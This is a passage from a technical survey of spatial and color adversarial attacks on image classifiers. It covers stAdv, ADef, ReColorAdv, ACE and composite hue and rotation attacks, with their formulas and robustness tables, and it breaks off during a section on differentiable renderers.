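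On MNIST, by contrast, gradient ascent's advantage over a random setting was smaller on the ℓ∞-trained network (6.8 points) than on the standard one (14.4 points). Training against pixel attacks therefore doesn't reliably make the gradient over rotations and shifts more useful, and the CIFAR-10 comparison alone can't show that smoothness was the cause.

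## Attacks through flow fields

Gradient ascent works much better on flow fields, which move each pixel separately, than on rotations and shifts. Both use the same bilinear sampler, but a flow field has 2,048 parameters for a CIFAR-10 image instead of three. Flow-field attacks fool ordinary networks on about 99% of images, so the sampler alone can't be why gradients fail on rotations and shifts.

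### stAdv

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, describe the best-known flow attack, stAdv. It stores a displacement w_p = (Δu_p, Δv_p) for each output pixel p and reads the original image at the position of p plus this displacement. The attacker chooses a wrong label t and looks for the flow field w that minimizes

$$L_{\text{adv}}(w) + \lambda\, L_{\text{flow}}(w).$$

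The first term is a margin loss aimed at the chosen label. With z_i as the logit of class i on the warped image, it is

$$L_{\text{adv}}(w) = \max\big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t,\; 0\big).$$

It is positive until t has the highest logit and zero from then on. The second term penalizes differences in displacement between each pixel p and its neighbors N(p):

$$L_{\text{flow}}(w) = \sum_p \sum_{q\in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2}.$$

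Xiao and colleagues set λ to 0.05 in their main experiments. If one pixel moves by half a pixel while its four neighbors stay still, the sum rises by 8 × 0.5 = 4, because it counts each pair from both sides. This adds 0.2 to the objective, so the move helps only if it reduces the gap between the logits by more than 0.2. Shifting the whole picture adds no penalty, because all neighbors move together. The penalty therefore limits distortion but sets no maximum distance.

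The solver is L-BFGS, which estimates the objective's curvature from the gradients of recent steps, without computing second derivatives. It uses this estimate to choose a direction, then searches along it for a good step length.

On three MNIST networks, stAdv succeeded on 99.95% to 100% of attempts. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 99.56% of attempts against a small residual network and 98.84% against one with about a hundred times as many weights. *SSTA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that stAdv succeeded every time on five ImageNet networks, including the newer vision transformers ViT and Swin.

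Training against pixel attacks protects only partly against stAdv. Xiao and colleagues tested networks they had trained in three such ways, one of them with PGD. The success rate of stAdv fell to between 28% and 50% on MNIST and between 30% and 49% on CIFAR-10. Two pixel attacks reached at most 9% on the MNIST networks and 23% on the CIFAR-10 networks. This comparison favors stAdv, because only the pixel attacks had a fixed limit.

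Xiao and colleagues tested whether the warped images still look natural by showing people an original and its warped version side by side for two seconds and asking which was more realistic. In 2,740 answers from 93 people, they chose the warped image 47.01% of the time, close to the 50% expected if nobody could tell the two apart. Liu and colleagues gave more than 20 participants 100 seconds per image, let them zoom in, and asked whether it was the same as the original. Participants spotted the change in over 90% of answers about images warped by stAdv. The warps can thus look realistic at a glance and still be easy to find in a careful comparison. The two studies may also have used warps of different strengths, since Xiao and colleagues tuned λ to keep the deformations small.

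### ADef

*ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) reaches similar success rates with a simpler search. It computes the smallest flow field that would change the label if the network's scores changed linearly with the displacements. It then applies that field and, if the label is still right, repeats the calculation on the warped image.

Let m(w) be the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct class on the warped image. At the start, m(0) is negative. Let d_p be the derivative of m with respect to the displacement of pixel p, a pair of numbers that multiplies the network's gradient at p by the slope of the image there. For small displacements,

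$$m(w) \approx m(0) + \sum_p d_p\cdot w_p.$$

Many fields bring the right-hand side to zero. ADef takes the one with the smallest sum of squared displacements:

$$w_p = -\frac{m(0)}{\sum_q |d_q|^2}\; d_p.$$

Suppose m(0) is −2 and 1,000 pixels each have a derivative of length 0.1. The sum in the denominator is 10, so each one moves by only 0.02 pixels. Together, these moves add 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 2, which offsets the −2.

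The formula moves pixels most where pixel values change sharply and not at all where the image is flat, so the displacements are concentrated along edges. Xiao and colleagues saw the same pattern in their fields. ADef then smooths the field with a Gaussian filter, a weighted average over nearby pixels, and rescales it so that the linear estimate still reaches zero. On MNIST, ADef tries every wrong class and picks the one that needs the smallest field, while on ImageNet it tries only the second most likely class.

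Alaifari and colleagues counted a run as successful if the label changed and no pixel moved more than 3 pixels in total. The averages in the table cover only successful runs.

| Network | Success | Largest displacement, average | Steps, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | 99.85% | 1.20 pixels | 7.0 |
| MNIST-B | 99.51% | 1.08 pixels | 4.4 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 98.94% | 0.60 pixels | 4.1 |
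| ResNet-101 (ImageNet) | 99.78% | 0.56 pixels | 4.2 |

Such small displacements can still change some pixel values a lot. In the Inception-v3 images, the most altered pixel in each image changed by an average of about 52 out of 255 brightness levels, while pixel attacks on ImageNet commonly allow 2. Gradients can therefore still be useful when an attack exceeds the usual limits on pixel changes.

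Training with PGD protected MNIST networks against ADef better than training on ADef's own images did. After PGD training, ADef's success rates were 6.67% for MNIST-A and 20.35% for MNIST-B, compared with 54.16% and 45.07% after training on ADef images. This may be because ADef stops as soon as the label changes, so its images are only barely misclassified, whereas adversarial training needs images with nearly the highest loss.

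### Flow attacks with a fixed limit

Without a displacement limit, an attack's success rate can't give a robust accuracy for a stated allowed set. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, therefore limit every displacement to 0.3 pixels on CIFAR-10, about 1% of the image width. They drop the smoothness penalty and run PGD on the flow field from a random start. At each step, the attack moves every pixel the same distance in the direction of its own gradient, then shortens any displacement over the limit. Like the rotation attack, it transforms the original image at every step, whereas ADef warps its previous result, usually about four times on ImageNet.

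Zhang and Wang also combine the warp with pixel noise of up to 8 brightness levels. Each round of this joint attack runs the network twice. It first updates the flow field, then warps the image again and updates the noise using the gradient at the new image. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for an ordinary network and for networks trained on images from multi-step attacks.

| Training | No attack | Flow | Pixel noise | Both |
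|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pixel noise | 85.7% | 45.6% | 44.9% | 11.6% |
| Flow | 91.0% | 70.8% | 18.7% | 13.4% |
| Both | 76.4% | 60.2% | 50.4% | 29.6% |

Twenty gradient steps of at most 0.15 pixels fooled the ordinary network on almost every image. Zhang and Wang note that this result differs from what Engstrom and colleagues found for rotations and shifts. Training on either attack gives some protection against the other, but a network trained on only one remains weak against the two combined.

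A faster version of joint training, which makes its examples with a single gradient step, appears to do better, but its reported accuracy under the joint attack is too high. The network had 92.1% accuracy on unaltered images, 64.0% under 20 steps of pixel PGD and 53.1% under 20 steps of the joint attack. When Zhang and Wang ran pixel PGD for 100 steps, accuracy fell to 52.7%. The joint attacker can always leave the flow field at zero and use noise alone, so worst-case accuracy under the joint attack can't be above 52.7%. The 20-step joint attack therefore missed some failures.

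*Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a flow field can strengthen an attack even when every image shares the same one. One noise pattern fooled the ImageNet network GoogLeNet on 90.60% of images. A pattern three quarters as strong, combined with one mild flow field, fooled it on 94.42%.

### Why gradients work better on flow fields

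The simplest explanation is that a flow attack can move each pixel in whichever direction raises the loss. A rotation attack stops when the pixels' contributions to the derivative of the loss with respect to the angle cancel, even though the individual contributions usually aren't zero. Every rotation is also a flow field, so a flow attack could start from that rotation and raise the loss further.

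In the 1,000-pixel example, a flow attack closed the gap with displacements of 0.02 pixels. Suppose that all the derivatives are horizontal, their signs are random and every pixel must make the same horizontal shift. Most contributions cancel, and the sum is typically about √1,000 × 0.1 = 3.2 instead of 100. The linear estimate of the required shift is then 0.63 pixels, about 32 times the flow attack's displacement. At that distance the interpolation blur is past its peak at half a pixel, and the estimate may no longer hold. In a real image, nearby derivatives are related, so the flow attack's advantage is probably smaller.

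Small displacements also keep the gradient accurate. A pixel that moves by 0.3 pixels usually stays among the same four source pixels, where the slopes change little. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image by 30° moves its corners by about 11 pixels, far beyond the four source pixels to which the first gradient applied. A flow attack can succeed before the false maxima from periodic blur matter. The kink at zero displacement also has little effect, since ADef starts there and usually needs only a few steps.

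A flow attacker's task is easier because it needs only some failure, not the worst one, but this can't explain why gradient ascent works better on flow fields than on rotations and shifts. Gradient ascent over rotations and shifts also needed only a wrong label, and it missed most of the errors that grid search found. The lack of a distance limit in stAdv doesn't explain the difference either, because Zhang and Wang's attack left only 0.1% of images correctly classified with a limit of 0.3 pixels.

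These results agree with Engstrom and colleagues' remark that the low dimension of their problem "seems to make non-concavity a crucial obstacle". They do not prove it, because flow attacks differ from rotation attacks in both displacement size and number of parameters. Low dimension also doesn't always make gradient ascent fail, since ascent over the same three parameters did much better on the CIFAR-10 network trained against pixel attacks than on the standard one.

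The local maxima of a flow attack may have similar losses, as Mądry and colleagues found for pixel attacks, but this is still a conjecture. Nobody appears to have published a test of it using many restarts around the same image. A grid search is impossible, because even two values for each of the 2,048 parameters would give about 10⁶¹⁶ settings. This uncertainty hardly matters for an ordinary network, since gradients already find failures on nearly all images. But the true robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network could be well below the 45.6% or 70.8% in the table.

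Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, come closer to testing the effect of dimension. They combined a flow field with a six-parameter affine transform, which can rotate, shift, scale and skew the image, and ran gradient ascent on all the parameters together. In their plots, the loss surface of this combined attack on CIFAR-10 looks smooth, and they conclude that the flow field largely removes the unevenness that Engstrom and colleagues saw. But the plots vary thousands of displacements along with the six affine parameters, so they don't show the loss over angle and shift alone. A slice through so many dimensions can also look smooth because it misses the peaks.

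### Smoother warps with fewer free parameters

If the success of gradient attacks depends on the number of parameters, the attacks should weaken as a warp becomes smoother, because neighboring pixels can no longer move independently. Alaifari and colleagues ran ADef on Inception-v3 with increasingly wide smoothing filters while keeping the 3-pixel limit.

| Filter width σ | Success | Largest displacement, average | Steps, average |
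|---|---|---|---|
| no smoothing | 99.12% | 0.53 pixels | 5.2 |
| 1 pixel | 98.94% | 0.60 pixels | 4.1 |
| 2 pixels | 95.91% | 0.77 pixels | 4.0 |
| 4 pixels | 86.66% | 0.96 pixels | 4.4 |
| 8 pixels | 67.54% | 1.17 pixels | 5.5 |

The success rate falls by almost a third, which fits the explanation but doesn't show that the gradients have become misleading. ADef keeps going until the label changes, so a failed run may have changed the label with a displacement of more than 3 pixels. Smoother fields may need larger displacements. The number of steps in successful runs also hardly changes, so the linear estimate still worked well in those runs. Alaifari and colleagues add that a 3-pixel limit may be too strict for smooth fields, whose larger displacements are harder to see.

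Even the widest filter leaves far more freedom than a rotation. If pixels move independently only when they are about 30 pixels apart, an image 299 pixels wide has roughly 100 independent regions and 200 free parameters. Gradients should start to fail somewhere between three parameters and a few hundred, a range that ADef's experiment does not test.

*SRAW-Attack* (2026) uses fewer parameters. It moves a set of control points to fool networks that recognize targets in radar images, and a thin-plate spline, a formula for smooth bending, shifts the rest of the image to match. The attack backpropagates through the spline, and the paper argues that the low-dimensional, smooth form helps by "constraining the search space and stabilizing the optimization". Engstrom and colleagues suggest the opposite, but both could be right. A smooth warp can prevent erratic steps by single pixels and still leave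 the search with fewer ways around a low local maximum.

A direct test would vary the number of control points on the same network and images, from a single point that shifts the whole image to one point per pixel. It would keep the maximum displacement fixed and compare each gradient attack with a random search that uses the same number of network runs. If dimension is the cause, the gradient attack should do worse than random search when there are few control points and better when there are many. If the size of the displacements matters more, reducing the maximum displacement should help the gradient attack even with a single control point.

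### Local and global weaknesses

Although a flow field can represent any rotation, flow attacks rarely produce one. Sun and colleagues inspected images from stAdv-type attacks and found that the attacks rearrange pixels locally, mostly where colors change sharply, and barely alter the object's overall shape. The result looked the same whatever weight they gave the smoothness penalty. They judged this by eye, but the mathematics of the attack also suggests it.

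The penalty in stAdv discourages rotation. Rotating a 32 by 32 pixel image by 1° gives every pair of neighboring pixels slightly different displacements, which together add about 3.5 to the objective if displacements are in pixels and λ is 0.05. A rotation of 30° adds about 100, while moving one isolated pixel by half a pixel adds only 0.2. Even without the penalty, each pixel follows its own gradient, and nothing makes the pixels turn together around the center. The attack usually finds an error long before any pixel has moved as far as a large rotation would move it.

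Xiao and colleagues averaged each pixel of the adversarial CIFAR-10 images with its eight neighbors, which restored the correct label for 45% to 50% of them. This also suggests that much of the effect is local. Blurring is not a defense, though, because stAdv succeeded nearly every time when the attacker included the blur in the gradient calculation.

Sun and colleagues compared the two weaknesses on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 object classes. They attacked an ordinary network and a PGD-trained one with flow fields and with affine transforms, using gradient steps for both attacks, and averaged the accuracy over several attack strengths.

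| Image collection | Attack | Ordinary network | PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | flow | 14.36% | 38.23% |
| MNIST | affine | 16.70% | 12.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | flow | 9.34% | 72.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | affine | 57.28% | 18.94% |
| Caltech-256 | flow | 34.59% | 87.96% |
| Caltech-256 | affine | 49.73% | 21.71% |

PGD training makes networks much more robust to flow fields but appears to make them less robust to affine transforms. Sun and colleagues call the second effect a fundamental trade-off and explain it using saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the network's output. PGD-trained networks rely on a few pixels along an object's outline, while networks trained on affine transforms are sensitive to pixels across the whole image.

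The apparent trade-off that Sun and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 could also come partly from their affine attack. In the tests by Engstrom and colleagues, gradient ascent over rotations and shifts also made the standard network look more robust than the one trained against pixel attacks, but grid search reversed the order. The affine attack may have the same flaw. On MNIST, however, grid search confirms that training against pixel attacks makes networks more vulnerable to rotations and shifts.

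The improvement against flow fields is easier to trust, because gradient-based flow attacks are strong on ordinary networks and Zhang and Wang measured a similar gain. But a network that withstands flow fields may still fail when the whole image is rotated, and a gradient attack can miss most harmful rotations even if it finds nearly every harmful flow field.

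## Attacks through color mappings

A color mapping changes pixel values but leaves every pixel in place, so it needs no resampling, unlike a rotation or translation. Gradient attacks on colors fool ordinary networks on most images, but the strongest results come from mappings with dozens to thousands of parameters. There is little evidence that gradients beat random guesses for mappings with only a few parameters, such as a single hue shift.

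### ReColorAdv

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) describes ReColorAdv, an attack that recolors an image with a single function f, so pixels that start with the same color end with the same color. The attack can lighten every pixel of a certain red, but it can't lighten some of them and darken others. People notice such uniform changes less than separate changes to single pixels, so Laidlaw and Feizi allow the uniform changes to be larger.

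A color has three coordinates, such as its red, green and blue values, so all possible colors fill a cube. ReColorAdv places a regular grid of points g_j in this cube and stores a new color θ_j for each point. These new colors are the transformation parameters. A color between grid points maps to a weighted average of the new colors at the eight corners of its grid cell. This is trilinear interpolation, the three-dimensional version of the bilinear sampler's rule.

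The RGB grid has 25 points in each direction, about 11 brightness levels apart. With three coordinates per point, that makes 46,875 parameters, about 15 times the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. ReColorAdv is therefore not a low-dimensional attack, although many of the parameters have no effect on a given image because its 1,024 pixels use at most 8,192 of the 15,625 grid points.

The new color at a grid point may differ from the old one by at most 0.1 in each RGB coordinate, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 25 of 255 brightness levels, compared with 8 in the usual pixel attack. Within this limit, the attack minimizes

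$$\max\big(z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i,\; 0\big) + \lambda \sum_{j}\sum_{k\in N(j)} \big\|(\theta_j-g_j)-(\theta_k-g_k)\big\|_2 .$$

The first term is a margin loss like stAdv's, except that any wrong label counts as success. (Laidlaw and Feizi print the difference with the opposite sign, which fits an attack targeting a chosen label y.) The second term is stAdv's smoothness penalty, applied to the color changes of neighboring grid points. The weight λ is again 0.05.

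The attack runs PGD for 300 steps with Adam, an optimizer that adapts each parameter's step to its recent gradients, and keeps the result with the lowest loss. Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate of 0.001 at each step, so the 300 steps can cover a total distance of about three times the RGB limit.

Distances in RGB don't match perceived color differences well, so Laidlaw and Feizi prefer CIELUV, a color space with one coordinate for lightness and two for color. Equal distances in CIELUV correspond to roughly equal perceived differences. Their CIELUV grid has 16 lightness levels and 32 steps in each color direction. With more lightness levels, the attack sometimes turned the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

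On CIFAR-10, ReColorAdv lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 92.2% to 5.9% in RGB and to 3.0% in CIELUV. Converting images to grayscale before classification didn't help, because the attack can still change lightness. The accuracy of a network trained that way fell from 88.3% to 4.1%.

### The backward pass

Let x_p be the original color of pixel p and w_j(x_p) the weight of grid point j in its cell. The new color and the gradient are

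$$x'_p = \sum_j w_j(x_p)\,\theta_j, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j} = \sum_p w_j(x_p)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_p}.$$

The gradient for a grid point adds up the loss gradients of all pixels with nearby colors, wherever they are in the picture. These contributions can cancel, for example when a red car stands in front of a red wall and lightening the car and darkening the wall would each raise the loss.

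The weights depend only on the original image, so they stay fixed throughout the attack and the new colors are a linear function of θ. In RGB, a gradient step on the grid colors therefore changes the image exactly as the derivative predicts, apart from clipping. Working in CIELUV adds some curvature because the colors must be converted back to RGB. Rotations are different because changing the angle samples new source pixels, where the slopes are different.

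Color mappings don't move pixels, so they also cause no blur that comes and goes with fractional shifts, no black border, and no change in which values a strided layer keeps. That leaves the network's own response to color, which can still have several peaks. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) traced gradient ascent on hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation from 20 starting points each, and describe the loss landscape as highly complex and non-convex.

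### Clipping at black and white

Pixel values must stay between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so a program clips any value outside that range. A small change in the parameters doesn't change a clipped pixel, so its derivative is zero.

One example is the brightness and contrast mapping (1 + c)x + b, with c = 0.2 and b = 0.05. The derivative of an unclipped output pixel is 1 with respect to b and x with respect to c. The table shows three pixels with made-up loss gradients.

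| Original value | New value | After clipping | Loss gradient | Share of ∂L/∂b | Share of ∂L/∂c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.29 | +0.3 | +0.30 | +0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | −0.5 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.13 | 1.00 | +0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | −0.20 | −0.19 |

Without clipping, the third pixel would add 0.80 and 0.72, and the sums would be +0.60 and +0.53, so clipping this one pixel reverses the direction of both steps. The reversed gradient is correct because a pixel that is already white can't get any brighter.

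Clipping can also create peaks in the loss. Suppose the loss gradients never change and c stays at 0.2. The loss then rises with b until b = −0.08, where the third pixel reaches white, and falls after that. Past b = 0.4, the second pixel is white too, so its negative contribution to the slope disappears and the loss rises again. The loss therefore has a valley between two high points, even though the network in this example responds linearly. In a real photograph, thousands of pixels reach white at different settings, so each change in slope is small unless a large area, such as a bright sky, clips at the same time.

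### Hue and the edges of grid cells

Hue is a position on the color wheel, from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. An attack can shift every pixel's hue by the same angle. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) wraps hue around, so a shift past the end of the scale continues from the beginning. The formula given by Hsiung and colleagues instead clips hue at both ends of the scale. With a shift of −150°, a green pixel at 120° should become a pinkish red at 330°, but their formula stops it at pure red, where the derivative of its hue with respect to the shift is zero.

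The range of the hue shift causes a similar problem. Shifts of −180° and +180° give the same picture if the hue wraps around, but a projection that keeps the shift between these limits treats them as opposite ends. An attack that climbs toward +180° stops there, even if the loss continues to rise beyond it. Letting the shift wrap as well removes this false maximum.

Gray pixels have no hue. Two nearly gray colors can differ by a hundredth in one channel and lie on opposite sides of the color wheel, so the conversion from RGB to hue has very large derivatives near gray. A single hue shift avoids this problem because the attack converts the original image only once, and the shift leaves gray pixels gray. The problem does occur when the attack changes the image before the hue shift, because the gradient for that earlier change must pass back through the conversion.

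The conversion from hue to RGB has a kink at every sixth of the color wheel. As pure red turns toward yellow, only the green value rises, and past yellow only the red value falls. Laidlaw and Feizi found the derivative of the color conversion too discontinuous for PGD, so they replaced standard HSV (hue, saturation and value) with an approximation. In a 100-step test, attacks using the approximation lowered accuracy to 2.1%, compared with 4.4% for attacks in CIELUV. The limits in the two spaces may not allow equally visible changes, so this doesn't prove that one is easier to search.

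ReColorAdv's color mapping f also has kinks at the boundaries between interpolation cells. These kinks don't affect the derivative with respect to the grid colors, because each original color stays in its cell. They matter only if another attack changes the image before the recoloring, so that the mapping's input colors change during the search.

### Color, flow and pixel noise together

Combining attacks can produce images that no single attack can. For example, suppose an image has two gray pixels, 0.5 and 0.8, and one attack may scale all values by up to 10% while another may add noise of up to 0.03 to each pixel. Darkening by 10% changes the pixels to 0.45 and 0.72, and noise can then raise the first to 0.48. Noise alone can't produce this result because the second pixel changed by 0.08, and scaling alone can't because the two pixels changed in different proportions. Laidlaw and Feizi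 prove that combining attacks has this effect for any grayscale image that isn't too dark.

"Functional Adversarial Attacks" tested ReColorAdv in CIELUV together with stAdv and pixel noise of up to 8 levels, optimizing the parameters of all three attacks at once. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for networks trained in different ways. TRADES is a training method designed to resist pixel noise.

| Training | No attack | Color | Flow | Noise | Color and flow | Color and noise | All three |
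|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Color | 88.7% | 45.8% | 3.6% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Noise | 84.8% | 50.6% | 16.0% | 30.6% | 11.7% | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Color and noise | 88.5% | 19.5% | 2.7% | 7.5% | 2.8% | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| All three | 88.9% | 17.2% | 3.5% | 7.3% | 3.3% | 5.5% | 3.6% |
| TRADES | 84.4% | 59.2% | 26.6% | 53.6% | 17.5% | 22.0% | 5.7% |

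Training against noise protects against recoloring better than training against recoloring does, at least under this attack. Protection in the other direction is weak.

After color and noise training, the combined attack left 4.6% of images correctly classified, but flow alone left only 2.7%. As in Zhang and Wang's joint attack, gradient ascent therefore missed harmful settings even with thousands of parameters.

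Attacks that run for too few steps explain part of such shortfalls. For the network trained on all three attacks, accuracy under all three was 8.8% with 100 steps and 3.6% with 300. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that combined attacks need more steps because they have more parameters. They used 100 steps during training, so the networks learned from weaker examples than they later faced.

Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, combine color and flow by applying a flow field only to an image's two color channels, leaving its brightness channel unchanged. On CIFAR-10, this fooled a ResNet-50 on 98.1% of colorful images, compared with 97.3% for stAdv. Limiting each displacement to less than a pixel lowered the rate to 88.8%. With no time limit, people judged the altered image to be the same as the original 78% of the time, compared with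 51% for stAdv and 87% for two identical images. The attack also uses the bilinear sampler, but the resulting blur affects only the colors.

### Filters with a few dozen parameters

Laidlaw and Feizi also tried a mapping with a separate curve for each channel, which has only 75 parameters in RGB instead of 46,875 if they kept the same resolution. It lowered accuracy to 9.3%, compared with 8.2% for the full grid in the same 100-step test. The attack therefore kept almost all its strength with about 75 parameters, a number in the range that the flow experiments did not test.

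Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, reach a similar result with the kind of curve that photo editors use. Their attack, ACE, divides the brightness range into K equal pieces and gives each piece its own slope. A pixel with value x in piece k becomes

$$F_\theta(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\theta_i + \big(Kx-(k-1)\big)\,\theta_k, \qquad \theta_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{K}\theta_i = 1.$$

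Each θ_i is the rise of the curve across one piece, and the image stays unchanged if all of them equal 1/K. With four pieces and rises of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, a pixel at 0.6 lies 40% of the way through the third piece and becomes 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.62. The derivatives of this new value with respect to the four parameters are 1, 1, 0.4 and 0. The curve always maps black to black and white to white, so it never pushes a pixel out of range, and clipping can't remove the pixel's gradient.

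With 64 pieces and at most 500 steps of Adam, ACE fooled five ImageNet networks on 93.2% to 99.9% of images. Its lowest rate was on Inception-v3, where ReColorAdv reached 79.3% and a version of it that makes larger changes reached 89.2%. Zhao and colleagues also report that ACE beats a random search over its own filter, which is the most direct evidence that gradients help in searching color parameters. Whether this holds with equal compute depends on how many network runs each search got, since a gradient step takes about as much compute as two runs.

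ACE only penalizes large changes, so it has no fixed allowed set. Its successor, AdvCF, has one because it sets an upper and a lower limit on each parameter (*Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020). AdvCF also divides the gradient by its size, so every step has a fixed length. The paper criticizes ReColorAdv for defining its parameters on a grid while limiting the change in pixel colors.

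A filter whose curve can only rise also restricts the attacker, because a pixel that starts lighter than another can't end up darker. *ALA* (2022), an attack on lightness, attributes a success rate about 10% below that of comparable attacks to this rule. The suspected weakness was therefore the set of allowed filters rather than the gradient. *ALA* lets the curve fall as well as rise and adds random starting points.

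### Random hue and saturation shifts

Hosseini and Poovendran use no gradient and only two parameters, a hue shift and a saturation shift, each applied equally to all pixels. They try up to 1,000 random settings. The hue shift can take any value, while the range of saturation shifts starts at zero and widens with each try, which favors images with natural colorfulness.

This random search over hue and saturation lowered a VGG network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first try, which shifted hue randomly and left saturation unchanged, was enough for more than 14% of images. A network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against pixel attacks fell from 87.3% to 8.4%, while a network trained on images with randomly shifted colors had 69.1% accuracy under the same search. Hosseini and Poovendran ran no gradient attack on hue and saturation, so they did not measure whether gradients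 would do better with the same amount of compute.

### Composite attacks

Hsiung and colleagues use gradients on single color settings. Their composite attack applies hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation one after another, each with its own search. Each search starts at a random value and takes ten steps, following the sign of the derivative. The step sizes follow from their rule of one eighth of the range. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary ResNet-50 networks under each search alone and under all five together.

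| Setting | Allowed set | Step | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | | 95.2% | 76.1% |
| Hue | −180° to 180° | 45° | 81.8% | 50.9% |
| Saturation factor | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.075 | 94.0% | 72.5% |
| Brightness shift | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.05 | 92.1% | 69.2% |
| Contrast factor | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.075 | 93.7% | 71.8% |
| Rotation | −10° to 10° | 2.5° | 88.1% | 68.2% |
| All five, best order found | | | 44.2% | 20.6% |

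A 45° step moves the hue most of the way from red to yellow, so the search is more like a coarse scan than a climb and can skip a narrow range of harmful hues. On CIFAR-10, it fooled the network on 14.4% of the images the network had classified correctly, about the same share that Hosseini and Poovendran fooled with one random hue shift. The networks differ, but the similarity suggests that the gradient may add little to the random start.

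The order of the changes also matters. When the attack searched for a harmful order along with the settings, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 44.2%, compared with 59.7% for random orders. Optimizing all five settings at once lowered the success rate from 53.6% to 30.9%. Hsiung and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of variables. Another possible cause is that a joint search sends each setting's gradient back through all later changes, including the conversion to hue, whose derivatives are extreme near gray.

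The search also moves away from harmful settings after finding them. Hsiung and colleagues normally stop the search at the first wrong label, and without this rule the attack's success rate falls by about 2%.

Hsiung and colleagues report that their attack beats grid search over the five settings with much less computation, the opposite of what Engstrom and colleagues found for rotations and shifts. But a grid is inefficient in five dimensions. Trying five values per setting takes 3,125 runs and tests only five hues. The same number of random draws would test 3,125 hues. Hsiung and colleagues did not run a random search with equal computation, so the advantage may come from the grid's weakness.

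### Random and gradient attacks side by side

*Natural Color Fool* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested several color attacks, each with its default settings, against the same ResNet-18 on 1,000 ImageNet-type images. The network mislabeled 16.1% of the images without an attack.

| Attack | Search | Images mislabeled |
|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Poovendran | random | 93.4% |
| ColorFool | random | 93.0% |
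| ReColorAdv | gradient | 98.6% |
| ACE | gradient | 99.4% |

ColorFool draws new colors at random but, as *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) explains, keeps sensitive regions within natural color ranges. The gradient attacks beat it by five to six points. Their advantage may not come from the gradient. The published limits allow ColorFool 1,000 random tries, which take about as many network runs as ACE's 500 gradient steps, but the two attacks search different sets of colors. ColorFool chooses only two shifts, while ACE's filter has dozens of parameters, so the lead could come from the more flexible mapping.

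Yuan and colleagues' attack combines random search with gradient ascent. It draws 50 realistic color distributions at random, keeps the most harmful one and refines the resulting color transform with 15 gradient steps. It repeats this ten times and returns the best result. The attack fooled the ResNet-18 itself 92.9% of the time, no more often than random search did. But it was designed to transfer between networks, and its images fooled a different network, VGG-19, 72.1% of the time, compared with 39.9% for ReColorAdv.

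Recent tests don't settle the comparison. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) allows any hue shift and scales saturation and contrast by factors from 0.1 to 1.9, but it draws these settings at random instead of searching for the worst ones. Theau and Ducoffe's 2026 landing test varied contrast only together with the roll angle, so it doesn't show how well a gradient attack works on contrast alone.

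## Attacks through differentiable renderers

A renderer redraws the whole image for each setting of the scene, unlike a color mapping or a two-dimensional rotation, so the image can change abruptly when one surface moves in front of another. This problem affects gradient attacks on object pose or camera position, but not attacks on lighting, which need only a few steps.

### From a scene to pixels

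Most renderers describe an object as a mesh, a set of small triangles whose shared corners are its vertices. For a pose attack, θ contains six numbers: the yaw, pitch and roll angles and three shifts. The renderer turns and shifts each vertex v with

$$v' = R_{\text{yaw}}\,R_{\text{pitch}}\,R_{\text{roll}}\,v + t,$$

where each R is a rotation matrix and t holds the three shifts. If the vertex is now at (X, Y, Z), with Z as its distance from the camera, it appears in the image at (FX/Z, FY/Z), where F is the focal length in pixels. With F = 500, a vertex 2 units to the right and 10 units away appears 100 pixels to the right of the center. If the object moves back by one unit, the vertex appears at 90.9 pixels.

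For each pixel, the renderer then finds the triangles that cover it and picks the one nearest the camera. It computes the color from that triangle's material, the light and the direction the surface faces. Kato, Beker and colleagues (2020) point out in *Differentiable Rendering* that every step has a derivative except the choice of triangle. Suppose a uniformly white triangle covers the center of a pixel in front of a black background. Moving the triangle slightly leaves the pixel white, so the derivative is zero. Once the triangle's edge passes the center, the pixel turns black. Nearest-neighbor interpolation failed in the same way, with a slope of zero between jumps.

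A real camera averages the light over the area of each pixel, so the pixel's value changes gradually while an edge crosses it. The derivative of this average has two parts:

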